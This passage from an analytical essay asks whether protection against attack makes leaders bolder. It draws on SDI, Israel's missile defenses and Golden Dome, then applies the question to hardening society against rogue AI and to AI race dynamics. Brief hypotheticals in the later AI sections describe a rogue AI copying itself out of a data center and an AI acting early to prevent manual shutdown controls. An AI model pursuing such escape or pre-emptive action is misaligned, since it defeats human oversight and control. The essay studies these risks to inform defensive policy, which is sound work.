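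Reagan's own intelligence officials worried that disarmament would embolden the Soviet Union. In early 1987 Gates sent the White House a paper on what would happen if both countries gave up ballistic missiles (*Memorandum From Acting Director of Central Intelligence Gates*). The analysts thought this could increase the Soviet "propensity for risk-taking", because Soviet leaders might expect a weaker American response. They still considered war unlikely. Both countries kept their missiles, so the forecast was never tested, but it shows that American officials took seriously the possibility that a safer Soviet Union would take more risks.

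Some of Reagan's advisers did become bolder about the ABM Treaty. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting* shows Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger pressing Reagan in February 1987 to deploy a first phase of SDI as soon as possible and adopt a looser reading of the treaty. Weinberger cited the program's "astonishing success," which is hard to reconcile with Yonas's description of it a few months earlier. The United States never deployed that first phase. Weinberger's willingness to strain the treaty for a future defense is not evidence that he or Reagan was more willing to risk a war.

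The clearest American loss from SDI came at Reykjavik, where Reagan, to keep testing the system, turned down the largest arms cuts either country had ever offered. Even if he had accepted them, the cuts might not have survived objections within both governments.

### Did SDI help end the Cold War?

The historian John Lewis Gaddis wrote that the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) "may well have pushed" Soviet leaders "over the edge". On this view, SDI confronted them with a technological race they could not win, and they chose reform and concessions instead. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's former national security adviser, reportedly called SDI the greatest sting operation in history.

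Several of Kataev's documents count against this. They show that Soviet officials hardly considered SDI before agreeing in late 1984 to resume arms talks, and that they did not soften their main positions to restart the talks. The most expensive projects in the Soviet response were already under way, and most of the new ones never got beyond research. Officials also believed they could defeat an American missile defense system for much less than it would cost to copy it.

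Podvig goes further and says that the cost of the arms race was a very low priority for the leadership at the time of Reykjavik. That is difficult to accept, because a few days before the summit Gorbachev warned the Politburo that the Soviet Union might be drawn into an arms race "beyond our strength", and said that the existing race was already at the limit of what the country could manage. Kataev worked on the defense industry, so his papers are a better guide to weapons programs than to Gorbachev's worries about the economy.

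But Gorbachev was talking about the arms race as a whole, and he may have exaggerated to win support for large concessions. In another post-summit record published by the National Security Archive, a Soviet speaker said the Americans were wrong to think an arms race could exhaust the Soviet Union, though this may have been bravado.

The INF Treaty is equally ambiguous evidence. The National Security Archive's *INF Treaty 1987-2019* (2019) describes significant Soviet concessions, including an agreement to destroy a new missile, the Oka. A government losing an arms race might have made them. But the first concession was to stop demanding limits on SDI as a condition of the treaty, and leaders who thought SDI was about to ruin them would have been unlikely to drop that demand.

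Participants' memories do not resolve this. Velikhov called the claim that SDI brought down the Soviet Union "a kind of a historic injustice", but he had advised Gorbachev and had his own record to defend. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, told Yonas in 2014 that Gorbachev had been convinced the Americans already had a successful technology. The 1986 briefing paper for Gorbachev contained almost the opposite assessment, that the United States would spend the next several years on demonstration tests. Records of how the Politburo divided money between weapons and the civilian economy in 1986 and 1987 would be better evidence, especially any that showed what leaders expected to spend if SDI went ahead.

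## Do leaders take more risks behind a shield that works? Israel since 2011 and Golden Dome

Israeli leaders have fought several wars behind defenses that could protect most of the population, which no Cold War leader ever did. In 2011 Israel deployed the first battery of Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets. Israel also has David's Sling and Arrow for larger missiles, and a detailed warning network. By 2014, more than 70 percent of homes had shelters.

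### How well Iron Dome worked

Israeli officials said that Iron Dome stopped 85 percent of its targets in 2012 and about 90 percent in 2014, during two campaigns against Hamas in Gaza. Outsiders could not check these figures. The physicist Theodore Postol studied videos of the interceptors and thought they destroyed fewer than 5 percent of their targets.

The damage on the ground offers another way to estimate how well Iron Dome worked. Interceptors protect both people and buildings, while shelters and sirens protect only people. If casualties per rocket fall but damage claims do not, shelters probably deserve the credit. If both fall together, interceptors probably do. Comparing those two campaigns with earlier fighting in Lebanon and Gaza, and adjusting for the size of the warheads, gives these estimates:

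| | 2012 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Rockets threatening populated areas that Iron Dome stopped | Under 32% | 59–75% |
| Further cut in casualties from better civil defense | Up to 36% | 57–75% |

The method cannot rule out other causes, such as changes in where militants aimed, but casualties fell sharply. In the 2006 Lebanon war, nearly 4,000 rockets reached Israel, killing 42 people and injuring 1,489. In 2014, nearly 3,000 rockets killed two people and injured 83. Shelters and warnings prevented the most casualties, at the lowest cost.

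### Restraint in 2012 and 2024

Azriel Bermant thinks missile defense used to make Israel more restrained. In *Why Missile Defense Now Raises the Risk of War* (Foreign Policy, 2026), he argues that Iron Dome removed the need for a bloody ground offensive in Gaza in 2012. Israel bombed Gaza for eight days that November and did not invade.

If the lower estimate for 2012 is right, Israeli leaders held back partly because they trusted a shield that stopped fewer than a third of the dangerous rockets. In that case, false confidence may have kept them calm, though critics of shelters had expected it to make leaders reckless.

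A shield can remove one reason for a ground war without removing the others. In 2014 Iron Dome worked about twice as well, but Israel still sent in troops, largely to destroy tunnels under the border, which interceptors could not stop.

The exchange with Iran in April 2024 is a better example of restraint. Israel had killed several senior Iranian generals in Damascus, and Iran replied with about 320 missiles and drones. Israeli, American, British, French and Jordanian forces stopped 99 percent of them. President Biden reportedly advised Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu to "take the win", and Israel answered with only a small strike. If hundreds of Israelis had died, Netanyahu would have found that advice much harder to follow.

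But the exchange began with an Israeli attack. Netanyahu may have been more willing to order it because he expected the shield to limit the damage from retaliation, though there is no direct evidence of this.

### The attack on Iran in June 2025

On June 13, 2025, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and missile programs, starting a twelve-day war. Bermant argues that confidence in the shield strengthened Israel's belief that it could absorb Iran's retaliation with manageable civilian casualties. Bermant cites no cabinet records for this. However, CTech, an Israeli business news site, reported that Israel upgraded its Arrow system days before attacking and had prepared for larger barrages than Iran managed to fire. Israeli planners clearly treated defense as part of the operation, but any government that expected retaliation would have done the same. President Kennedy, for example, asked about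 protecting cities when he was already considering an invasion of Cuba.

Payne (2025), a longtime critic of mutual vulnerability, draws the opposite lesson in *Why Does America Need Golden Dome?* and argues that the shield limited the war. Israeli aircraft destroyed about half of Iran's missile launchers, but Iran kept firing until the war ended. Payne thinks that without interceptors, Israel would have had to attack Iran much more extensively to stop the missiles before launch.

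Their figures differ only slightly. Bermant gives an interception rate of 86 percent and at least 33 Israelis killed, and Payne about 90 percent and 28. Fabian (2025), in *The Israel-Iran war by the numbers, after 12 days of fighting*, also counted 28 dead, from about 550 missiles and 1,000 drones.

Bermant and Payne could both be right, because they are writing about different decisions. Confidence in the shield may have made Israel more willing to start the war, and the shield's success may then have made it less willing to expand the war. If interceptors cut Israeli deaths in such a war tenfold, they would have raised expected Israeli deaths only if they also made the war more than ten times as likely, which seems improbable. But the shield did not protect Iranians, who suffered far more deaths than Israelis, so any increase in the chance of war would have raised expected Iranian deaths.

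Payne also suggests a reason for the timing. Iran had roughly 2,500 ballistic missiles and was building about 50 more each month, faster than Israel and the United States could make interceptors, so Israeli leaders could expect their shield to be less effective against a later attack. This would have given them a reason to fight soon, even if the shield had not made them more confident about war in general.

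### Other reasons Israel attacked

Israel had spent more than a year destroying Iran's best air defenses, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Shallow Ramparts* (2025). Iran shot down no Israeli fighter jets during the war, the conflict monitor ACLED (2025) reports. With Iran so poorly defended, Israel would have been tempted to attack even with a weaker shield of its own.

Iran's allies had also weakened. *The Fallout from the Failure of Israeli and Iranian Deterrence*, from the Middle East Institute at NUS, cites the heavy losses of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia that Iran had armed, and the fall of the Syrian government in December 2024. Israel therefore had less reason to fear a second front.

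At most, the shield helped Israeli leaders launch an attack they already wanted. Israel had bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, when it had no missile defense, and Netanyahu had been threatening Iran's nuclear program for many years.

### When interceptors ran short in 2026

If protection made attacks easier to order, leaders should have hesitated when it ran low. Events in 2026 provide a rough test.

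In mid-January President Trump called off a strike on Iran at the last moment. Israel Hayom (2026) cites reports that Netanyahu had asked for a delay because Israel was not ready, and notes that factories could not make interceptors much faster. Ynet's *Israel urged US to delay Iran strike*, citing CNN, also reports Israeli fears that missile defenses were overstretched. But Israeli officials also doubted that the Iranian government would fall without a long campaign.

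The United States then strengthened the shield by sending more Patriot interceptors and a THAAD battery, which can hit ballistic missiles above the atmosphere. American officials said that a decisive strike would require strong protection for Israel and American forces against Iran's response, according to a report carried by Israel Hayom. On February 28 the United States and Israel attacked, killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

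Trump ordered this attack even though General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had warned him that a major campaign would drastically deplete interceptors and that Caine saw no quick way to replace them, according to The Times of Israel's *'Trump’s hawkish thinking aligned with Netanyahu’s'*. In Air Force Times' *Trump approved Iran operation after Netanyahu argued for joint killing of Khamenei*, officials say that the capture of Venezuela's president in January had helped push Trump toward attacking Iran.

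Israel's defenses again stopped most of the missiles, though less reliably as the war went on. The Israeli military reported an interception rate of about 92 percent on March 22. Al-Quds' *Hebrew Report Reveals Air Defense Systems Failed to Intercept a Quarter* (2026) cites Israeli press reports that 77 of nearly 650 missiles got through during the war, including about a quarter of those fired in the last week. Other Israeli counts put the number fired nearer 550. Direct strikes killed 24 people in Israel, according to an interim summary reported by Israel National News.

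Much of this shield was American. The United States fired more than 200 THAAD interceptors to defend Israel, roughly half its stock, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That gave Trump some influence over Israeli decisions. When Israel and Iran exchanged fire again in June, he warned Netanyahu that Israel might have to fight alone if it went back to war, according to Axios' *How Israel and Iran nearly pulled Trump back to war* (2026). Netanyahu still struck Iran but canceled a larger attack. He may have feared losing American interceptors, but he also stood to lose American bombers and diplomatic support.

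In July, after 13 nights of bombing in a dispute over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, Trump shelved plans for a much larger offensive. ANI's *Trump Shelves Iran Strikes Over Air Defence Shortages* (2026) summarizes a New York Times report that commanders had warned him about Patriot supplies. Their concern had grown after an Iranian missile recently killed three American service members in Jordan. ABC News' *Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says* (2026) cites one estimate that the United States had used about two-thirds of its Patriot interceptors by August. Each replacement costs about $4 million and can take two years to make.

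Trump denied that shortages had anything to do with the pause, according to the public broadcaster PBA. Some of his advisers preferred economic pressure and diplomacy. The American commander in the region saw no point in continuing the limited bombing without a return to major combat, according to Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026). Mark Cancian, who wrote the stockpile estimate, thought the shortage was probably one factor in the decision.

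These episodes are stronger evidence than the attack of June 2025, because the same leaders faced the same enemy with different levels of protection. They hesitated in January and July, when interceptors were scarce, and attacked in February after reinforcing the shield. Politics and military aims were also changing, so the shield does not fully explain their decisions. But senior officials treated protection from retaliation as a condition for a large attack, though Trump did not always insist on it.

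A country can also become bolder without a good shield. *Iran's New Security Doctrine and Its Old Dilemma* (Vatanka, 2026) describes a growing Western view that Iran came out of the war more willing to take risks, even though its defenses had failed. Iranian leaders had survived the worst attack they had feared, and some apparently concluded that force brought results.

### What Golden Dome is supposed to do

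The United States is planning a much more ambitious defense of its own territory. On January 27, 2025, Trump ordered work on a shield against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China. The order called it "The Iron Dome for America", and the administration later renamed it Golden Dome. Unlike SDI, it is meant to combine existing interceptors on land and at sea with new ones in space.

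The Pentagon's first goals are narrower than the order. In September 2026 General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, said it was giving priority to defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack against the homeland". A decapitation attack is a surprise strike on a country's leaders. According to Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the program would first connect existing systems by 2028, then add new technology, such as lasers or other directed-energy weapons, by 2035.

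Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that did everything Trump's order called for. Twelve companies have passed the first ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

### The argument over Golden Dome

*The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) argues that the system would be ineffective and dangerous. It says Russia and China can see the system's huge budget and aims, and would respond to what it might become by adding warheads and building weapons to evade or attack it. Robert McNamara made a similar prediction about the Soviet Union in 1967.

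Lamb and Grego are especially worried about interceptors that hit missiles while their engines are still burning. The defender would have only a few minutes to fire, so crises would become faster, more automated and more prone to mistakes. A false alarm could then set off the defense before anyone could check it.

Supporters reply that American vulnerability does nothing to deter Russia or China. Payne argues that their own vulnerability to American weapons deters them, and that Golden Dome would help those weapons and the people who control them survive a first strike. He has a good case on this point, because protecting leaders and missile forces makes retaliation more certain, as defending silos would have done in the 1970s. The system becomes more dangerous if it can also protect American cities from a weakened Russian or Chinese response, which is what Trump asked for in his order.

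Payne also wants Golden Dome to make American leaders less afraid. He argues that fear of nuclear escalation made them very cautious about helping Ukraine, and that Russia and China hope to use the same fear to keep the United States from defending its allies. With better protection, a president could resist such threats. Payne counts this as stronger deterrence and says it involves no trade-off. But a president who is less afraid of escalation will sometimes take risks that a more frightened one would refuse. Herman Kahn and Leo Hoegh recommended shelters partly for this effect, and Kahn at least admitted that protection could involve a trade-off.

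Russia and China objected to the plan in a joint statement in May 2025, calling it deeply destabilizing. Payne dismisses such complaints as propaganda, since both countries have their own missile defenses. It is too early to tell how much the two countries will change their forces in response. China's nuclear expansion and Russia's work on the new weapons that Putin announced in 2018 both began years before Trump's order.

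### From conventional missiles to nuclear ones

The Alma Center's *Summary of Iran-Israel War on the Israeli Front* reports that between 50 and 60 Iranian missiles struck populated or built-up parts of Israel in June 2025. They killed 28 civilians, about one for every two missiles. The same number of nuclear warheads would have destroyed the country. An interception rate of 86 or 90 percent was good enough for Israeli leaders to risk a conventional war, but it would have been useless to them in a large nuclear one.

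The Israeli evidence is more relevant to a small nuclear attack. Suppose North Korea could fire ten missiles at American cities, and the shield had an independent 90 percent chance of stopping each one. It would stop all ten only 35 percent of the time, so the United States would lose at least one city about two times in three. At 99 percent per missile, the shield would stop all ten about 90 percent of the time. A president who believed it was that reliable might consider attacking North Korea's nuclear sites, as Israel attacked Iran's, especially if he already wanted to.

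## The claim that hardening society against rogue AI would encourage risk-taking

The worry about hardening society against rogue AI is that people who decide how fast to build AI will take more risks if they expect society to cope with the results. Hardening consists of many separate measures, because no single defense could protect a country. Most of these measures would also help against criminals, hostile governments and ordinary accidents.

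### What hardening consists of

A rogue AI would need computers, money, materials or human help to do serious damage. Hardening makes these harder to get and makes the damage easier to repair:

| Measure | How it helps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Faster software patching | Closes security holes before an attacker can use them | Some old equipment is hard to update |
| Replacing weak cryptography | Protects data and logins with codes that known attacks cannot break | Cannot protect encrypted data that someone has already copied |
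| Screening DNA orders | Lets companies that make DNA refuse orders for genes from dangerous germs | Buyers can turn to a company that does not screen |
| Backup controls for infrastructure | Keeps hospitals and power grids running when their main systems fail | Costs money for equipment that is usually idle |
| Incident response | Helps people report, isolate and repair failures quickly | Starts only after something has gone wrong |

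*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) suggests several of these measures, including backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the electric grid. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) discusses DNA screening.

These measures would offer little protection if people gradually handed control to AI because it seemed more efficient than human managers. To address that danger, Bernardi and colleagues propose limits on automating important decisions, thorough audits, and government agencies with the power to remove harmful AI systems from critical roles.

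### Why protection might make developers and states less careful

Risk compensation can happen without a race. *Notes on risk compensation*, an online essay, describes a single AI lab that decides how capable a system to build after other people have done safety work. The lab gains more from a more capable system, provided the system causes no catastrophe. If that work makes every system safer, the lab may build a more capable one, which in some cases raises the chance of catastrophe. In the essay's example, if airplanes were still as likely to crash as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes.

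The essay suggests that something similar may already have happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback. This training method uses people's judgments to make AI more reliable, which may have made some labs comfortable releasing more capable models. A lab could also respond to outside safety work by doing less of its own.

But further safety work eventually made flying much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly. The essay leaves open how large risk compensation is in AI. It may be larger than in aviation, since a more capable model can be worth far more to its developer than a slightly faster flight is to an airline.

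Some advocates of hardening want developers to respond in this way. Bernardi and colleagues argue that a better-prepared society could use capabilities that are now too dangerous, such as detailed knowledge of viruses, and could accept more open release of model weights, the files that let others run and modify a model. They count this as a benefit, much as RAND in 1958 counted greater "freedom of action" as a benefit of civil defense. It may well be a benefit, but developers would then release some systems they would otherwise have held back.

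Applied to states, the argument is that a government that expects to survive an AI accident, whether its own or a rival's, has less reason to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hardening might have the same effect as lowering the risk, because it would make a disaster less damaging to both.

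Governments may also harden their countries to compete. The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) presents resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive national AI strategy. A country that follows this advice might race harder, or it might simply recover better from mistakes it would have made anyway.

There is some evidence that rivalry is a strong cause of risk-taking. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe development and unsafe development that helped them catch up. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponents' earlier choices. If real developers behave the same way, a rival's lead could affect their choices more than the state of the country's hospitals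 and power grids. But the participants were playing a simplified game and did not risk losing a company or a country.

### How a safety gain can raise the total risk

Political scientist Robert Trager and several colleagues have modeled races between developers in which a more powerful system is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. Developers can use a safety improvement to make the same system less dangerous or to build a more powerful one.

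Suppose a developer choosing between two systems counts losing the race as a harm of 30 and a disaster as a harm of 100.

| System | Chance of disaster | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5% | 45% | 50% |
| Powerful | 21% | 75% | 4% |

The cautious system's expected harm is 20 (5 from disaster and 15 from losing), and the powerful system's is about 22, so the developer chooses the cautious one.

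Suppose that safety research cuts the powerful system's chance of disaster from 21 to 16 percent and raises its chance of winning to 80 percent. The system's expected harm falls to about 17, and the developer switches to it. The chance of disaster therefore rises from 5 to 16 percent, even though the research made the powerful system safer. If the research had cut that system's risk below 5 percent, the switch would have reduced the danger.

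Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) work out when this can happen in a race between two states, in a preliminary draft titled *Safety Not Guaranteed*. The states must be holding back from the most dangerous version of the technology they can build. There must also be a much safer version that performs well enough to be worth using, but not so well that the dangerous version stops being tempting. If the states are already using the most dangerous version, making it safer reduces the risk.

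In one of their examples, the rivals are not very hostile and the safer version carries a 5 percent risk of disaster each time a state uses it. If the most powerful version carries a risk above about 20 percent, neither state uses any version while one is ahead, and both use the safer version if the other catches up. If that risk is below about 17 percent, both always use the most powerful version they have. Reducing the risk from 21 to 16 percent would therefore end their restraint. More hostile rivals are more likely to be using the most powerful version already, so the same reduction is more likely to help.

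Hardening society differs from this kind of safety research because it reduces the harm from a disaster, not the chance of one. In the two-system example, suppose that hardening halves the harm from a disaster to 50. The total expected harm is now about 12 from the powerful system and 17.5 from the cautious one, so the developer again switches to the powerful system. The chance of disaster rises from 5 to 21 percent, so the expected harm from disasters roughly doubles, from 5 to 10.5, even though each disaster does half as much harm. If hardening had instead cut the harm to a tenth, the developer would still have switched, but the expected harm from disasters would have fallen to 2.1.

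In Stafford and colleagues' model, the rivals' choices depend on how bad losing is compared with a disaster, so halving the harm from a disaster has the same effect on those choices as doubling the hostility between the rivals. They find that more hostility either raises the lowest achievable chance of disaster or leaves it the same. Hardening, which reduces the harm from a disaster, can therefore make a disaster more likely in their model but never less likely.

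These results depend heavily on the numbers. If the developer in the example counted losing as a harm of only 10, neither the safety research nor the halving of harm would make it switch. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive version of a closely related model, calls a rise in total risk highly unlikely in practice. Such a rise requires a safety improvement that works at every level of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins. Developers are more likely to cancel out part of the improvement by taking more risk, or in bad cases all of it.

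### If dangerous systems will come anyway

Bernardi and colleagues argue that society has to adapt because no one can restrain every developer for long. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organizations had trained a total of 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Some developers release models without safeguards, small teams can cheaply remove safeguards from others, and thieves may steal models that companies keep private.

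If this is right, hardening may save many lives without making dangerous systems much more common. A careless developer in a country with weak rules, or someone who steals a model, is unlikely to consider whether hospitals have backup power before releasing it.

The argument is weaker for the most advanced systems. Falling costs let small developers copy what the leading companies could do several years earlier, but only a few companies can build the newest models at any given time, and their decisions could still depend on how well prepared they think society is. Bernardi and colleagues also want to use the most advanced models to find and fix security holes before attackers with ordinary models can exploit them. That gives the leading companies a good defensive reason to stay ahead, but a company eager to race could easily use it as an excuse.

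Their definition of adaptation also leaves out the effect that critics fear. It covers reducing the harm from AI while "holding fixed" which capabilities developers create and how widely those spread. This is useful for comparing measures, but it cannot show whether developers would build or release more once the measures were in place.

Hardening could also weaken the case for regulation. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* includes an argument for building resilience to deal with misuse. Thompson, a critic, replies that some AI risks are unknown even to the developers, which may justify treating AI as an exceptional technology. A government cannot prepare very specifically for a danger nobody has identified, although backup systems and practiced repair crews would help in many kinds of emergency. Bernardi and colleagues want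 both adaptation and limits on AI systems, but a legislature that has just paid for better defenses may be less willing to impose limits.

Some hardening programs began before the danger was clear. Bernardi and colleagues cite DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and its health counterpart ARPA-H, which invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding security holes. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes ways to measure how resilient societies are to advanced AI. With good measurements, leaders who overestimate their country's protection could correct their mistake, though a high score could also encourage leaders to take more risks.

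### Leaving AI projects open to sabotage

The closest modern counterpart to mutual vulnerability is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Hendrycks and colleagues describe in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect that if a country were about to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, a rival would fear for its survival and try to sabotage the project, perhaps starting with cyberattacks and eventually bombing the data centers. If every government expected this, none would gain by rushing ahead.

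The threat works only if AI projects remain vulnerable, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise governments against hardening data centers and compare this restraint to the 1972 ABM Treaty. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) adds that a country that hardened its AI projects and refused to negotiate would confirm its hostile intentions.

A developer needs good security to keep criminals from stealing its models, even if it isn't racing to build superintelligence. From abroad, though, its precautions could look the same as preparations for such a race. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney says that people who favor deterrence by sabotage might want companies to avoid the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals can watch and disrupt their work. But the same weaknesses would help terrorists, and perhaps a rogue AI trying to copy itself out of the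 data center.

Critics have raised several other problems:

- Rivals may not know how close a project is to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the proposal assumes.
- The threat may not deter. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, point out that a country that stops its program loses about as much as one whose program is sabotaged. It might as well keep going.
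- Sabotage could lead to war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals would have only missiles left to threaten them with.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fear of superintelligence would tempt governments to attack whether or not anyone adopted the proposal. They also argue that the threat would be useful even if it did not stop a determined country, because that country would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centers and would progress more slowly. This partly answers Rehman and colleagues, but the slowdown would then come from the hardening that Hendrycks and Khoja want countries to avoid.

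Delaney estimates a 25 percent chance that sabotage or the threat of it will delay AI development by at least six months. He sees a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that China would resort to serious sabotage if it expected this, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down if China did so. These are personal judgments, and he treats them as largely independent.

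The proposal calls for leaving data centers, not the public, exposed, so it gives no reason to oppose backup power for hospitals or screening of DNA orders. But faster patching and stronger cryptography would protect both data centers and hospitals, and a government could hardly promise to keep them out of data centers while allowing them in hospitals.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

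Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5 about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so fixing them requires different cryptography. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat and that the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers, did not share the weaknesses.

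Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, connects the findings to a National Security Agency warning, issued three days earlier, to move to the new standards immediately. Both companies had planned to switch their own systems over several years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

They also defended continuing to test their models' cryptographic abilities. They argued that they need to know these abilities before releasing a model, that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that adversaries could make the same discoveries if legitimate researchers slowed down. But they restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their strongest models and withheld their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

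A critic of hardening could say that the companies kept looking for weaknesses because a replacement was available. This is partly true, because extra time helps defenders only if they have something to switch to. Without a safe replacement, the companies might have decided that looking further was too dangerous.

But the case does not show that hardening caused the research to continue. The companies found the weaknesses before the government called for a faster switch, so the research led to the hardening. Two of their reasons for continuing, the need to test models before release and the risk that adversaries would find the weaknesses anyway, would apply even if no one could replace the old cryptography quickly. There is also no comparison case in which similar companies made the same discovery without a replacement available. And the companies became more careful in some ways, which simple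 risk compensation would not predict.

The models were unreleased, so the companies may have been holding back their most dangerous systems, as Stafford and colleagues' condition requires, or they may just have been running ordinary pre-release tests. Better evidence would be internal records showing that either company would have stopped or delayed the work if it had expected the switch to take ten years. If the companies remove the new safeguards as soon as their own systems are safe, while many hospitals and banks still use the old cryptography, that would suggest that being protected had made them less careful about everyone else.

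## Where the nuclear argument applies to AI and where it fails

The Cold War case against protection applies fairly well to a few AI defenses, such as hardened data centers, but poorly to most others, such as backup power for hospitals. That case depended on two governments being able to destroy each other. A rogue AI is not a government, and a company that builds AI has less at stake than a president deciding on war.

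### Who would retaliate?

A partial missile defense can reward a first strike because it can stop much of the victim's weakened retaliation. If a company loses control of an AI system, there may be no victim to fire back, and hospital generators give nobody a reason to strike first. Leaving the power grid fragile would not discourage a rogue AI from attacking it.

Hardening hospitals and power grids also leaves other countries' nuclear forces intact. A grid that could withstand cyberattacks would weaken a rival's threat to black out cities, but the rival would still have its warheads.

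The argument does apply to defenses that weaken a rival's means of sabotage or retaliation, such as hardened data centers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a standoff based on threats of sabotage is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's AI work and can disrupt it. Delaney suggests that people who want the United States to race should favor hardening data centers in advance and spreading training across many sites, in case development has to go underground. A rival that saw this construction might attack before it was finished, as Lewis Strauss suggested the Soviet Union might do during a shelter program. *Against racing to AGI* describes another danger, in which a government fires missiles at a data center because it wrongly concludes that its rival is training its most advanced system there.

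*The Jackpot Jinx* rejects the nuclear comparison even here, arguing that threats of sabotage never produce a balance that neither side would gain by upsetting. If that is right, rivals would be more likely to miscalculate, but there would be little reason to think they would ignore hardened data centers.

AI-assisted missile defense is the other main example. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published in AI Frontiers, argues that disarming a nuclear power has so far been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that with a stronger missile defense, a first strike can succeed while destroying fewer of the enemy's weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja include advanced missile defense among the weapons superintelligence might produce. According to a Lawfare article, countries that feared losing their ability to retaliate would probably take dangerous steps to keep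 it.

Someone who thinks the nuclear analogy holds more widely could argue that the AI itself is the opposing side. *Lessons from the Cold War* draws a lesson from the nuclear stalemate for humanity and artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with the full range of human abilities. Suppose a rogue AI runs in data centers that people can still switch off, but only with great harm because the economy depends on them. Manual controls in hospitals and power plants would reduce that harm, so people would be readier to switch the AI off. An AI that predicted this might act before the controls were in place, which is a reason to install them before any system could exploit the delay. Without the controls, the harm might be too great for people to switch the AI off at all.

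### What a developer stands to lose

A nuclear war would threaten a president's own country, voters and family. But a developer that releases a dangerous model keeps the profit, while most of the harm may fall on other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this a market failure and notes that companies have less reason to prevent harm that is delayed, widely spread or hard to trace.

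Exposure may therefore restrain developers less, which leaves less restraint for hardening to remove. Much depends on the share of the harm a developer would bear. Suppose releasing a model early would earn a company $3 billion but carry a 1 percent chance of an $800 billion disaster, an expected harm of $8 billion. If hardening reduces the cost of the disaster to $500 billion, the expected harm falls to $5 billion.

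| Share of the harm the company bears | Before hardening | After hardening | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Releases | Releases | Falls from $8 billion to $5 billion |
| Half | Holds back | Releases | Rises from zero to $5 billion |
| All | Holds back | Holds back | Stays at zero |

In this example, hardening backfires only when the company bears half the harm, because that share makes it cautious before hardening but not afterward.

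Real developers may be in that position for some kinds of harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) finds little evidence that the major developers would be too poor to pay for the damage they cause. But it argues that they are unlikely to be liable for many harms that arise when several AI systems interact, because it would be hard to prove who caused them. Hardening might therefore reduce a company's caution only about accidents that investigators could trace to its model.

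Economic models of AI races show why it matters whose losses hardening reduces. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models three competing labs that would lose everything they hope to gain if a catastrophe occurred. Each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds and ignores losses to anyone outside the labs. With illustrative numbers, the labs get through a dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule setting the best pace for the three labs together, the stage would take 69 months and the chance would be 6 percent.

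Backup power for hospitals would not affect the labs' choices in this model. When safety research becomes more productive, a catastrophe becomes less likely, and the labs respond by racing faster, which cancels 26 to 34 percent of the safety gain. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), too, a disaster ends both firms' profits, so one firm's caution also protects the other. Hardening society would make the firms less cautious only if it protected those profits.

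The nuclear argument applies best to the worst AI disasters, in which a company's executives would die with everyone else, as a president could in a nuclear war. If executives believed that hardening could make such a disaster survivable, they might take more risks. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* suggests that even the risk of their own deaths may not restrain people. It describes a "suicide region" in which the American and Chinese governments both know that AGI is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first. If that is right, there is almost no restraint for hardening to weaken. But developers do keep some models unreleased, so something is restraining them.

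### Who else might become bolder

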